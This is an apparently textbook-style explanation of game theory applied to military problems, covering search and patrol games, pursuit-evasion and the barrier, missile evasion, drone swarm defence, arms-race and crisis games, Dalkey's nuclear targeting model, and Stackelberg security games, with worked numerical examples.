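A Red submarine must pass through one of two channels, and Blue has time to search only one. If Blue searches the channel the submarine is using, it detects the submarine with probability 0.6 in channel 1 and 0.3 in channel 2, where the water is noisier.

| Chance of detection | Submarine in channel 1 | Submarine in channel 2 |
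|---|---|---|
| Blue searches channel 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Blue searches channel 2 | 0 | 0.3 |

If Blue searches channel 1 with probability x, it detects a submarine there with probability 0.6x and one in channel 2 with probability 0.3(1 − x). These probabilities are equal at x = 1/3, so Blue searches channel 1 a third of the time and channel 2 two thirds of the time, and detects the submarine 20% of the time whichever channel it takes. The submarine chooses between the channels with the same odds. Blue searches channel 2 more often, although detection is harder there, because the submarine prefers it. If Blue searched both channels equally often, the submarine would always take channel 2 and Blue would detect it 15% of the time. If Blue always searched channel 1, the submarine would take channel 2 and Blue would never detect it.

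If the true detection rate in channel 2 is only 0.1, Blue's odds guarantee a detection probability of 0.067 instead of 0.2. The correct odds, one seventh and six sevenths, would raise this only to 0.086, so most of the shortfall comes from the poor sensor. The error in the assumed rate therefore matters less for setting the odds than for a commander who has promised a 20% chance of detection.

Intelligence can justify moving away from these odds. *Search Games with Predictions* (2024) studies searchers with a prediction of the hider's location. If a report places the submarine in channel 1, Blue could search there two thirds of the time. It would then detect the submarine with probability 0.4 if the report is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. On average, this beats the safe 0.2 if such reports are right more than a third of the time.

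Blue may also be able to keep looking until it finds the submarine, in which case it wants to do so quickly. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, traces this game to work by Bram in 1963. The hider's natural strategy is to choose each place with probability proportional to the time a search takes there divided by the chance that it finds a hider who is there. For the two channels, if each search takes the same time, this again gives probabilities of one third and two thirds. The searcher's best reply is always to look where the chance of success per hour is highest, given earlier failures. Blue could start with channel 1, search channel 2 three times, and then return to channel 1.

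In a long search, however, the submarine can do slightly better than this. Against these odds, Blue's fastest searches take an average of 3.6 to 4.2 looks to find a submarine in channel 1 and 4.6 to 4.9 to find one in channel 2, so the submarine gains by using channel 2 slightly more than two thirds of the time. Lidbetter describes a similar failure in an example with detection rates of 1/2 and 15/16. The natural strategy is always optimal when the detection rates are equal, but there is no general formula when they differ. A recent algorithm converges on the best strategies, and the searcher never needs to mix more search sequences than there are hiding places.

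### Patrols, ambushes and searchers that the enemy can watch

An ambush can be treated as a search in which the searcher waits for the target. If an ambush succeeds with probability 0.6 on a forest road and 0.3 on an open one, the submarine table applies unchanged. The convoy and the ambusher each choose the open road two thirds of the time, and 20% of convoys are successfully ambushed.

*Quiz Show Games* (2026) describes a search and rescue game in which each search may leave the searcher unable to continue. Suppose a team is looking for a hostage in one of two villages. It always finds a hostage who is in the village it searches, but an ambush on the way out ends the mission 10% of the time at the first village and 50% of the time at the second. The team should start with the safer village five times out of six, while the captors should hide the hostage in the more dangerous one five times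 out of six. The team then finds the hostage about 92% of the time. Always starting with the safer village guarantees 90%, so a commander who dislikes random draws would give up less than two percentage points.

Randomising matters much more when the enemy can watch the search. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (Surve, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2026) models a hider that sees the first part of the searcher's route and can then move once, for a penalty. In the paper's numerical examples, the hider gains less when the penalty is larger or when it sees the route later. The hider also does worse against a searcher who expects the move. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory supported the work and employs one of its authors.

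For example, with three equally distant places to search, Blue can start at a random one and go round clockwise, or choose the whole order at random. Both methods take two looks on average against a hider who stays put. But a hider who sees the first stop of a clockwise search knows the rest, and can move to the last place if not already there. This raises the average to 2.33 looks, minus any penalty for moving. If the whole order is random, the hider learns nothing useful from seeing the first stop.

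A patrol has the same problem, but it also has to keep returning to the sites it guards. Suppose a guard visits one of four sites each hour, and a saboteur needs several undisturbed hours at one of them. The guard can follow a fixed circuit or choose a site at random each hour.

| Chance of catching the saboteur | Fixed circuit | Random site each hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage takes 3 hours, saboteur cannot watch | 75% | 58% |
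| Sabotage takes 3 hours, saboteur watches the guard | 0% | 58% |
| Sabotage takes 4 hours | 100% | 68% |

A saboteur who watches the guard leave can start at once and, if the job takes three hours, finish before the guard returns. If the job takes four hours, the circuit always catches the saboteur. A planner who is unsure how long the job takes, or whether the saboteur is watching, has good reason to accept the random patrol's lower chance of success.

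*A Surveillance Evasion Game with Continuous Sensor Redeployment via Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reports a physical test of a related game on a mock airfield. A small drone approached parked aircraft while three steerable cameras turned to keep it in view. The score was 0.685 when both sides used simple rules, 0.959 when only the cameras used the game's solution, 0.671 when only the drone did, and 0.945 when both did. Nearly all of the improvement came from the cameras, since the drone's choice of route changed the score by less than 0.02. The paper treats the scores as confirming that each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, but the test compared each strategy with only one alternative.

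### Pursuit and the barrier

In a pursuit, both sides keep making choices as their positions change. Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of such contests in the 1950s and called them differential games, because differential equations describe how the positions and headings change under both sides' controls. A strategy in these games is a rule that gives a control for every situation, rather than a path fixed in advance. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) explains that an evader may be able to escape by responding to the actual pursuit, even when no single path avoids every possible pursuit.

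The analyst first works out who wins from each starting position. From some positions, the pursuer can force a capture however the evader moves, which *Interception in differential pursuit/evasion games* (2011) calls a guaranteed intercept. From others, the evader can force an escape. Isaacs called the surface between these two regions the barrier. Neither team can guarantee a win from a position on the barrier, according to *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers* (2019).

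Suppose a Red boat is 20 km from a neutral harbour and can travel at 40 km/h, while a Blue boat can travel at 60 km/h. Both can turn instantly. Red needs 30 minutes to reach the harbour, and Blue can cover 30 km in that time. If Blue starts less than 30 km from the harbour, it can cut Red off. If it starts further away, Red escapes by heading straight in. Blue cannot catch Red on the way, because it could then follow Red's course to the harbour and arrive within 30 minutes, and it starts too far away to do that. The barrier therefore lies where Blue is 1.5 times as far from the harbour as Red.

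Close to the barrier, a small error in Red's speed can reverse the result. If Red can actually travel at 45 km/h, it needs only 26.7 minutes, and Blue has to start within 26.7 km. A Blue captain 28 km away who trusts the old figure expects a certain capture, but Red can force an escape. At 10 km, the same error would not change who wins.

Limits on turning make the problem harder. In Isaacs's best-known example, the homicidal chauffeur, a fast car with a limited turning circle chases a slower pedestrian who can turn instantly. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the evader can gain by hiding its top speed, again with Army Research Laboratory support. The pursuer assumes that the evader's top speed is the fastest it has seen so far.

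In the main example, the evader can move at 20% or 30% of the pursuer's speed, and it starts beside the pursuer and slightly behind. The pursuer should first turn away to make room if the evader is moving at the higher speed, and turn straight towards it if it is moving at the lower speed. The evader starts slowly to draw the pursuer into the wrong turn, then speeds up, which delays capture from 17 seconds to 20. Capture is certain in this version of the game, so the barrier separates the two turning directions rather than capture from escape.

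From other starting positions, moving slowly only helps the pursuer. The pursuer also can't protect itself by assuming that the evader is very fast, because it could then turn the wrong way against a slower one. Three seconds in one constructed example is modest evidence, but it shows that the evader can manipulate an estimate based on its observed speed.

### Missile guidance and evasion

Isaacs's equations are hard to solve for realistic aircraft. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) covers one workaround, the linear-quadratic game, which approximates the motion with linear equations and sets penalties that grow with the square of the miss distance and of each side's control effort. In 1965 Yu-Chi Ho, Arthur Bryson and Sheldon Baron used this approach to show that proportional navigation, a homing rule engineers already used, is an optimal pursuit strategy under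 certain conditions. Under this rule, a missile turns in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target rotates. If the line stops rotating while the range shrinks, the missile and target are on a collision course.

Other researchers solved less simplified games numerically. *A Numerical Analysis for Pursuit-Evasion Games under the Stackelberg Eqilibrium* (2026) cites studies of fighter manoeuvres, the interception of evasive warheads, and pursuit between two spacecraft, the subject of a 1973 U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology thesis.

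In simplified models, the evader's best strategy is often to turn as hard as possible one way and then the other. When to switch depends on how long the missile has left to fly, which models commonly calculate from the initial range as if the evader knew it exactly. *Bang-Bang Evasion* (2025) instead treats the length of the engagement as random, with known probabilities. Stagg, Peterson and Weintraub (2025), in *Probabilistic Weapon Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer*, allow for uncertainty about the pursuer's position, heading, speed, range and turn rate. They calculate which areas carry a high risk of capture and plan the evader's path around them. Both methods replace exact figures with probability distributions, which the analyst still has to justify.

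### A test with drone swarms

*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, compares differential-game tactics with simpler ones in simulation. In each trial, 10 to 16 defending drones try to stop 8 to 12 intruders from reaching 4 to 8 valuable sites. A defence succeeds only if it intercepts every intruder. The intruders either fly towards their targets or add one to three sudden turns on the way.

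| Defenders' tactics | Success, no evasion | Success, evasive turns |
|---|---|---|
| Each chases the nearest intruder | 15.7% | 14.6% |
| Defenders spread out to cover all intruders | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| Differential game | 96.6% | 96.8% |

The last two tactics faced the same 500 trials in each column. Against evasive intruders, the game tactics succeeded in about 11 more of the 500 trials, and Allen puts the probability that they are actually better at 99.9%. Without evasion, that probability is 85.8%. Assigning defenders sensibly produced by far the largest improvement, about 80 percentage points, and did not require a model of the intruders' choices.

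The remaining gain of 2.2 points may not come from game theory either. Both sets of tactics update target assignments during the engagement, but the simpler ones steer each defender towards its assigned target's current position. Under the game tactics, each defender plans a good position for its final approach and considers every intruder a possible target. A fairer comparison would include defenders that plan ahead in the same way but assume the intruders will fly straight.

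The simulated intruders also follow turns fixed before launch and never react to the defenders, although the game tactics are designed for an intelligent opponent. Allen acknowledges this, and that the defenders always see every drone, communicate without limits and are always faster than the intruders. Intruders that could see and dodge the defenders would be a much better test, and might well widen the gap between the two tactics or lower the success of both.

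## Nash equilibrium when both sides can lose

One side's success is nearly the other's failure in duels, searches and pursuits, but seldom in decisions about going to war, escalating a crisis or buying weapons. Both sides can lose a war, and both can save money by not building forces that would only cancel each other out. The RAND analyst Norman Dalkey, in *Games and Simulations* (1964), considered military games generally not zero-sum, except those about tactics and battles.

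The table for such a game needs two numbers in each cell, Blue's payoff followed by Red's. Blue can still calculate its maximin strategy from its own payoffs. But Red no longer has a reason to make Blue's result as bad as possible, so Blue may be guarding against a move that Red would never make.

### Nash's theorem and a method for small games

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. He assumed that players do not communicate or form coalitions. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies in von Neumann's minimax theorem.

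The proof uses a rule that adjusts every player's mixture at once, giving more weight to any pure strategy that would do better than the player's current mixture. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, guarantees that this rule leaves at least one combination of mixtures unchanged. In that combination, no pure strategy would do better than the player's mixture, so every player is already making a best response. The proof does not establish how many equilibria a game has or which one the players will reach.

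In a two-by-two game, an analyst can find the pure equilibria by marking Blue's higher payoff in each column and Red's higher payoff in each row. Any cell with both marks is an equilibrium. For mixed equilibria, Nash showed that a player uses only those pure strategies that do best against the opponent's mixture. If Red uses both of its options, they must therefore do equally well, and Blue's odds have to make them equal. Suppose Red's payoffs are a and b in Blue's first row and c and d in the second, and Blue plays the first row with probability p. Then

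p × a + (1 − p) × c = p × b + (1 − p) × d, which gives p = (d − c) / (a − b + d − c).

Red's probabilities come from Blue's payoffs in the same way. If either side's calculated probability is below 0 or above 1, the game has no equilibrium in which both sides mix.

### Two games about buying arms

Suppose Blue and Red must each decide whether to buy a new missile force.

| Blue's payoff, Red's payoff | Red refrains | Red buys |
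|---|---|---|
| Blue refrains | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Blue buys | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

Blue does better by buying whether Red refrains (60 against 50) or buys (20 against 0). The same is true for Red, so the only equilibrium is for both to buy. Each then gets 20 but would have had 50 if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, trace to an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at RAND in January 1950. Frank Zagare, in his chapter *Game Theory*, uses the same ranking of outcomes to explain why great powers sometimes pay for an arms race that leaves them no more secure.

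Now suppose a side that buys alone gains less, because its new missiles drive neutral states into the other side's alliance. Buying alone is worth 40 instead of 60, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| Blue's payoff, Red's payoff | Red refrains | Red buys |
|---|---|---|
| Blue refrains | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| Blue buys | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to refrain if it expects the other to. The payoffs come from Myerson's (2009) *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, which uses them for friendly and aggressive behaviour between two people. The game has two pure equilibria, one where both sides refrain and one where both buy. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side refrains with probability 2/3. Blue should refrain if it thinks Red is more than two-thirds likely to do so. But buying guarantees Blue 20, while refraining could leave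 it with 0, so a staff that follows the maximin rule will buy. If Red's staff is equally cautious, both sides end up in the worse equilibrium.

The two games call for different policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, Red buys whatever it believes about Blue, so promises of restraint achieve nothing. Blue has to change the payoffs, perhaps through a treaty with inspections and penalties that cut the value of buying alone from 60 to 40. In the assurance game, the obstacle is each side's doubt about the other, and better warning can reduce the trust each needs. If satellites would reveal a purchase early enough to raise the payoff from refraining alone from 0 to 15, Blue could refrain whenever it thought Red more than one-third likely to do the same. An agreement to refrain would also be self-enforcing in Holt and Roth's sense, because each side would want to keep it if the other did.

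Repetition can also make restraint possible in the prisoner's dilemma. Zagare and Slantchev credit Michael Taylor with showing in 1976, for a limited set of strategies, that rational players can cooperate if they care enough about the future. Suppose the two sides set their budgets every year, and each refrains from buying until the other buys, then buys every year afterwards. A side that buys first gains 10 in that year and loses 30 in every later year. Buying first is worthwhile only if that side values each year's payoff at less than 25% of the previous year's. If it could hide its purchases for three years, buying first would be worthwhile at any figure below about 63%.

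Blue can't tell from an arms race whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because mutual buying is an equilibrium in both. A staff that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma will never try restraint, while the opposite mistake may lead Blue to refrain alone and get 0. Blue's own preference for mutual restraint is not enough to justify refraining. If Red would still gain 60 by buying alone, Red will buy, and Blue should buy too. The advice therefore depends on what Red would gain from buying alone, and Blue may have little evidence about that.

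Holt and Roth note that people in laboratory versions of the prisoner's dilemma often cooperate to some extent, although the equilibrium predicts no cooperation. They think the equilibrium is still useful because it shows why cooperation is hard to maintain.

### Chicken and the choice among equilibria

In another kind of crisis, each side wants the other to give way. Suppose Blue and Red both send ships towards a disputed reef.

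| Blue's payoff, Red's payoff | Red holds back | Red presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Blue holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Blue presses on | 10, −10 | −50, −50 |

This game is Chicken. It has two pure equilibria, in each of which one side presses on and the other holds back. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side has a 20% chance of pressing on. The ships then clash 4% of the time and each side averages a payoff of −2, which is worse than if both had held back. If a clash cost each side 100 instead of 50, each would have a 10% chance of pressing on, and the chance of a clash would fall to 1%.

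In Chicken, the ships collide if each side plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, so Blue's staff cannot decide whether to press on just by finding all three equilibria. In a zero-sum game, it would not matter which equilibrium each side chose, because Nash showed that any equilibrium strategy for one player in such a game forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

The payoffs sometimes suggest which equilibrium players will choose. Nash included a small game with two pure equilibria and remarked that tests showed a tendency towards one of them. He gave no reason, but in that equilibrium each player uses the strategy with the better worst case. In Chicken, the strategy with the better worst case is to hold back, but both sides holding back is not an equilibrium because each would then rather press on.

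In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling looked for the answer outside the payoffs. He argued that people who can't communicate can still coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out. In his best-known example, recounted by the American Economic Association, people who had to meet a partner in New York City without arranging a place chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Two hostile states might likewise stop at a river because there is no other obvious place to stop beyond it. At the reef, a line midway between the two coasts might serve the same purpose if each navy expected the other to respect it.

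Zagare and Slantchev report the objection that focal points are subjective and therefore lie outside game theory. There is some experimental evidence that focal points help people coordinate. When Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked people to name any day of the year, 6% chose 25 December. When they rewarded people for matching someone else's answer, 44% chose it. But those people had no reason to prefer one date to another. At the reef, Blue may find the midway line obvious while Red points to an old treaty that gives it more. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that in standard theory, changing the labels on strategies leaves the game unchanged. Analysts therefore cannot find such a focal point by studying the payoffs. They need to know how both sides understand the place and its history.

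John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to devise a rule that selects one equilibrium for every game from the payoffs alone. According to Myerson, Schelling replied that any theorist's rule would be self-enforcing once everyone accepted it. Blue's staff therefore cannot predict what Red will do from a rule that only they have studied.

Chicken also makes a poor explanation of the Cold War peace, because mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. Schelling's answer was that even a small challenge might start an escalation that neither side could control. Suppose that pressing on leads to a clash with probability r even if the other side holds back. Blue's average from pressing on against a cautious Red is then

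10 × (1 − r) − 50 × r = 10 − 60r.

If r is above one sixth, this is negative, and holding back is best whatever Red does. Restraint is then an equilibrium, provided both sides believe the risk is real. Zagare and Slantchev note that later theorists disputed whether the argument is sound. A government that could commit before the other side chose would have a different reason to press on.

### Aiming at cities or at weapons

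Dalkey wanted to advise a government on what to target if deterrence had already failed. In his simplest model, each side, Red and Blue, can aim at the other's weapons or at its cities. If Red aims at weapons, Blue does better by aiming at cities. If Red aims at cities, Blue suffers unacceptable damage even if it aims at Red's weapons, so it loses nothing more by aiming at cities too. Aiming at cities therefore dominates for both sides, and both suffer unacceptable damage.

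Dalkey, in *Solvable Nuclear War Models*, then changed the payoffs. He assumed that each side has a critical level of damage and becomes more concerned about each further loss as it approaches that level. Blue's payoff is

D_R − D_B − A / (C − D_B) + 10,

where D_R and D_B are the damage to Red's and Blue's cities, C is Blue's critical level, and A sets the strength of the extra concern. The 10 only shifts the scale. Dalkey used C = 100 and A = 1,000, so the extra penalty is 20 when Blue's damage is 50, 100 when it is 90, and 1,000 when it is 99. At the critical level the penalty becomes infinite.

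Each side has 150 missiles and both attack at the same time. A missile aimed at a weapon destroys it with probability 0.2, and one aimed at a city always does one unit of damage. Dalkey found an equilibrium in which each side aims 37.5% of its missiles at weapons and suffers damage of 87, below the critical level. When Red follows this plan, Blue's payoff is about −68 for doing the same, −105 for aiming everything at cities and −108 for aiming everything at weapons.

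Without the extra concern about damage near the critical level, moving a missile from cities to weapons reduces the damage to Red by about one unit and saves Blue at most 0.2, so both sides aim everything at cities. Near Dalkey's equilibrium, a missile aimed at weapons saves Blue only about an eighth of a unit. But Blue is so close to the critical level that it values avoiding one unit of damage about as much as inflicting eight, so the two uses of the missile are equally good.

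The result depends heavily on the numbers in the payoff function. Dalkey read 0.375 from a table of payoffs, and his general formula gives 0.371. The table below shows the formula's results for other cases.

| Case | Share aimed at weapons | Damage to each side |
|---|---|---|
| Dalkey's numbers | 37% | 88 |
| Extra concern ten times weaker (A = 100) | 32% | 96 |
| Extra concern ten times stronger (A = 10,000) | 51% | 67 |
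| Critical level of 60 instead of 100 | 62% | 51 |
| Missiles twice as effective against weapons | 38% | 81 |
| Missiles only 1% effective against weapons | 35% | 97 |

In the last case, each side aims more than a third of its missiles at weapons the missiles almost never destroy. The benefit comes mainly from both sides sparing cities, and each does so only because its losses are close to the threshold at which they become infinite. A government that expected its losses to rise steadily, without such a threshold, would have much less reason to spare cities.

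Dalkey's new payoffs also leave the equilibrium in which both sides are ruined. If Red aims its entire force at cities, Blue's damage is between 120 and 150 whatever Blue does. Every choice then gives Blue an infinitely bad payoff, so aiming at cities is still one of its best responses. The same is true for Red if Blue aims its entire force at cities. Dalkey looked for equilibria only where the payoffs were finite, which excluded this one. Because it remains, each government still needs some reason to expect restraint from the other, as in the assurance game.

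Dalkey also considered the opposite assumption, that losing one or two more targets matters less to a nation already almost destroyed. Both sides could then prefer an outcome with more damage to each, which he thought unreasonable in an armed conflict. But he acknowledged that the literature did not establish increasing concern, particularly for Soviet values. In *Games and Simulations* he called for a great deal of study of whether critical levels exist before anyone took the analysis too seriously. His game is stronger evidence that changing the assumed values can reverse the targeting advice than that any particular share of missiles should be aimed at weapons.

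### The two bases when Red has different aims

The two-base problem also changes when Red and Blue value the bases differently. Blue still loses 10 if Red hits A uncovered and 6 if Red hits B uncovered. But Red now values a successful strike on A at only 4 and one on B at 8, because B stands on land that Red claims.

| Blue's payoff, Red's payoff | Red strikes A | Red strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Blue covers A | 0, 0 | −6, 8 |
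| Blue covers B | −10, 4 | 0, 0 |

There is no pure equilibrium. If Blue covers A with probability p, Red gains an average of 4 × (1 − p) by striking A and 8 × p by striking B. These are equal at p = 1/3, so Blue covers A one-third of the time in equilibrium. Red's equilibrium probabilities depend only on Blue's payoffs, which have not changed, so Red still strikes A 37.5% of the time and Blue still loses 3.75 on average. Red gains about 2.67 on average.

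Blue covered A 62.5% of the time in the zero-sum version, so its coverage of A has fallen by almost half. Although Red now cares more about B, in equilibrium it raids B no more often than before, because Blue's extra protection of B cancels B's extra appeal. An intelligence officer who learned of Red's preference would probably expect more raids there.

This is a prediction of how the two sides will play once each has adjusted to the other. It may not be good advice for Blue, which can still use its old mixture.

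| How often Blue covers A | Loss if Red strikes A | Loss if Red strikes B | Loss if Red strikes A 37.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (equilibrium) | 6.67 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 62.5% (maximin) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The two mixtures do equally well if Red plays the equilibrium, but only the maximin mixture limits Blue's average loss to 3.75 whatever Red does. Red could also play cautiously and strike A two thirds of the time, which guarantees it 2.67. Blue would then lose an average of 5.11 with the equilibrium mixture. The equilibrium mixture does better than the maximin mixture if Red strikes B more often than the equilibrium predicts. For example, Blue loses an average of 2.93 with the equilibrium mixture if Red strikes A only 20% of the time.

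Holt and Roth justify equilibrium as advice given to every player in a game. If the advice were not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by ignoring it while the others followed theirs. Blue's staff advises only Blue, so this argument does not require the staff to recommend the equilibrium mixture.

The equilibrium is a more plausible prediction for a long campaign. If Blue kept covering A 62.5% of the time and Red noticed, Red would strike B every time and average 5. Blue would then want to move its battery to B. The equilibrium is the only point at which neither side wants to change its odds, although the two sides may not settle there. The prediction is much weaker for a single raid. Holt and Roth point out that many military conflicts are unique to their time and place, so the players have no history to help them predict each other's choices precisely.

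Blue's staff also needs different information for each mixture. It can calculate the 62.5% from Blue's own losses, but the one third depends on its assumption that Red values the bases at 4 and 8. If Red actually valued them at 10 and 6, as Blue does, Red would strike A every time against the equilibrium mixture, and Blue would lose 6.67 on average.

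## Committing first in a Stackelberg game

When Red values the two bases at 4 and 8, the equilibrium mixture leaves Red indifferent between them, and Blue has no influence over which one Red strikes. Blue can gain some influence by choosing its odds first and letting Red learn them. Blue is then the leader in a Stackelberg game, and Red, which responds, is the follower. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) notes that this model requires the leader to be unable to go back on the commitment and the follower to see it before moving.

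### Why an announcement is not enough

Suppose Blue can deploy its border forces for attack or defence, and Red can reinforce the border or stand down. The payoffs come from an example in Conitzer's paper.

| Blue's payoff, Red's payoff | Red reinforces | Red stands down |
|---|---|---|
| Blue deploys for attack | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Blue deploys for defence | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Blue gets 1 more by deploying for attack than for defence, whatever Red does. If the two sides choose at the same time, Red expects Blue to deploy for attack and reinforces, and each side gets 1. If Blue first commits to a defensive deployment, perhaps by moving its tanks several days' travel from the border, Red does better by standing down, and Blue gets 2. Just announcing a defensive deployment would not work. If Red believed the announcement, Blue would get 3 by deploying for attack, so Red ignores it and reinforces.

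Commitment therefore makes a strictly dominated plan useful to Blue. Blue does even better if it commits to choosing between its plans with fixed probabilities. Suppose it deploys for defence 51% of the time, and Red knows this but cannot see which deployment is in place. Red averages 0.51 by standing down and 0.49 by reinforcing, so it stands down. Blue then averages (0.49 × 3) + (0.51 × 2) = 2.49.

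### A visible battery or a random schedule

In the two-base problem, Blue can put its battery at one base and let Red see it there, or it can commit to choosing the base at random each night with fixed odds. If Blue randomizes, Red learns the odds but not that night's result. If Red does see the result, randomizing does not help Blue.

If Red can see the battery, Blue does best to place it at A and loses 6. In the zero-sum version, where Red also values the bases at 10 and 6, a schedule that covers A 62.5% of the time brings the average loss back to 3.75. This is Blue's maximin result, and Conitzer notes that the leader's best mixed strategies in any two-player zero-sum game are its maximin strategies. Letting Red learn the odds therefore neither helps nor hurts Blue.

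Blue can gain by committing first when Red has different aims. In the table, Red values A at 4 and B at 8, while Blue still loses 10 or 6.

| How often Blue covers A | Red's average gain at A | Red's average gain at B | Red strikes | Blue's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 0 | A | 10 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 2.4 | A | 7 |
| 33.3% | 2.67 | 2.67 | Either | 6.67 or 2 |
| 35% | 2.6 | 2.8 | B | 2.1 |
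| 62.5% | 1.5 | 5 | B | 3.75 |
| Always | 0 | 8 | B | 6 |

When the battery is at A one third of the time, Red is indifferent between the two bases. If Red then strikes B, Blue loses an average of 2, because the battery is at B two thirds of the time and B is worth less to Blue. In the Nash equilibrium, coverage is the same but Blue loses an average of 3.75, because Red strikes A 37.5% of the time. Without a commitment, Red cannot always strike B in equilibrium, since Blue would respond by keeping the battery there every night. With a commitment, Blue leaves B uncovered one night in three, even though it knows Red will strike there, because covering A on those nights keeps Red away from the base Blue values more.

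### How Red breaks a tie

The loss of 2 depends on Red choosing B when it has no reason to prefer either base. An indifferent follower chooses the option that is best for the leader in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and the one that is worst for the leader in a weak equilibrium. Li and colleagues note that a strong equilibrium always exists but a weak one may not.

The two-base problem has no weak equilibrium. If Red breaks ties against Blue, Blue loses 6.67 by covering A exactly one third of the time. At any higher coverage, Red chooses B, and Blue's loss falls as coverage decreases towards one third. Blue can always do slightly better by moving closer to one third but does worse on reaching it, so no coverage is best.

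Blue can get almost the same result as in the strong version without relying on Red to break a tie in Blue's favour, by making Red strictly prefer B. If Blue covers A 35% of the time, Red strictly prefers B and Blue's average loss is 2.1. Each percentage point of coverage above a third adds only 0.06 to the average loss, while falling one point short of a third raises it from 2 to about 6.7. Blue should therefore choose slightly too much coverage of A over too little, especially if it is unsure of Red's values.

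### One linear program for each reply

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published an efficient way to find the best mixed strategy for Blue to commit to. For each of Red's options, the method finds the mixed strategy that is best for Blue among those that make that option Red's best response. Blue then commits to the best of these strategies.

As before, let yᵢ be the probability that Blue gives to option i and aᵢⱼ Blue's payoff when Red replies with option j. Let bᵢⱼ be Red's payoff. If Blue has m options, the program for Red's option j is:

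- maximise y₁a₁ⱼ + y₂a₂ⱼ + … + yₘaₘⱼ
- subject to y₁b₁ⱼ + … + yₘbₘⱼ ≥ y₁b₁ₖ + … + yₘbₘₖ for every other Red option k
- with y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ = 1 and no yᵢ below zero.

The two-base problem needs two programs, where p is the probability of covering A:

- Red strikes A: maximise −10(1 − p) subject to 4(1 − p) ≥ 8p. This requires p to be at most 1/3, and the best result is −6.67 at p = 1/3.
- Red strikes B: maximise −6p subject to 8p ≥ 4(1 − p). This requires p to be at least 1/3, and the best result is −2, again at p = 1/3.

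Blue keeps the second program's solution. The two programs give the same odds and differ only in Red's reply, so the strong tie-breaking assumption is built into the method. An analyst who uses the method should add the margin afterwards.

Some programs may have no solution. If Red could also strike a fuel depot worth 2 to Red, no schedule would make the depot Red's best target, because Red can always average at least 2.67 at one of the bases. The analyst can ignore the depot's program.

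A cruder approach is to try many schedules and see how Red would respond to each. With ten deployments and probabilities in steps of 1%, Blue would have to check about 4.3 trillion schedules and could still miss the best one. The linear programs give an exact answer, and their running time grows only moderately with the size of the payoff table. Conitzer and Korzhyk show how to merge these programs into one in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*.

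### What commitment is worth

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy gets at least as much as in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The main reason is simple. The leader can always commit to its Nash strategy, and the follower's Nash reply is then still a best response. If ties go the leader's way, it cannot do worse than before, and it may find something better.

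Their result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a neutral party draws a joint plan at random and privately tells each side its part, and neither side gains by departing from its part. So if Blue really can lead, it has no reason to prefer such an arrangement to leading.

The guarantee does not extend to weaker kinds of commitment. Blue loses 6 with a visible fixed battery, compared with 3.75 in the Nash equilibrium, so if Blue could commit only to fixed deployments, it would do better to hide the battery. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* considers leaders who can commit only to certain sets of actions, without fixing which action they will take, and finds that some of these arrangements leave the leader with less than its worst payoff in the simultaneous game.

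### When the Stackelberg and Nash strategies agree

Blue may not know whether Red has studied its schedule. This hardly matters in the two-base problem, because covering A one third of the time is both the Stackelberg and the Nash strategy. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, show how far this agreement extends to other security games.

In their security games, an attacker chooses a target and a defender spreads its resources among several. Covering a target always makes an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker, but the game need not be zero-sum. They prove that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy under two conditions:

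- The attacker strikes only one target.
- Any resource that can cover a group of targets together can also cover any smaller part of that group.

In the two-base example, if Blue covers A 40% of the time, Red strikes B and gains 3.2 on average. Blue can then improve its result by moving some coverage from A to B, which also lowers Red's gain. It can keep doing so until it covers A one third of the time, the point at which Red is about to switch to A and its best gain is 2.67. No other coverage keeps Red's best gain this low, and Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best gain. The second condition ensures that a defender can adjust its coverage of one target without affecting the others.

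Because the two models agree, Blue does not need to know what Red has observed, but it still needs its maximin coverage of 62.5% to guard against a Red that chooses badly.

Korzhyk and colleagues also model this uncertainty directly, with a known probability that the attacker has observed the schedule. When the two conditions hold, the Stackelberg strategy remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that probability is. If there is an even chance that Red has learned the odds, Blue can cover A one third of the time and expect to lose about 2.9, midway between 2 and 3.75.

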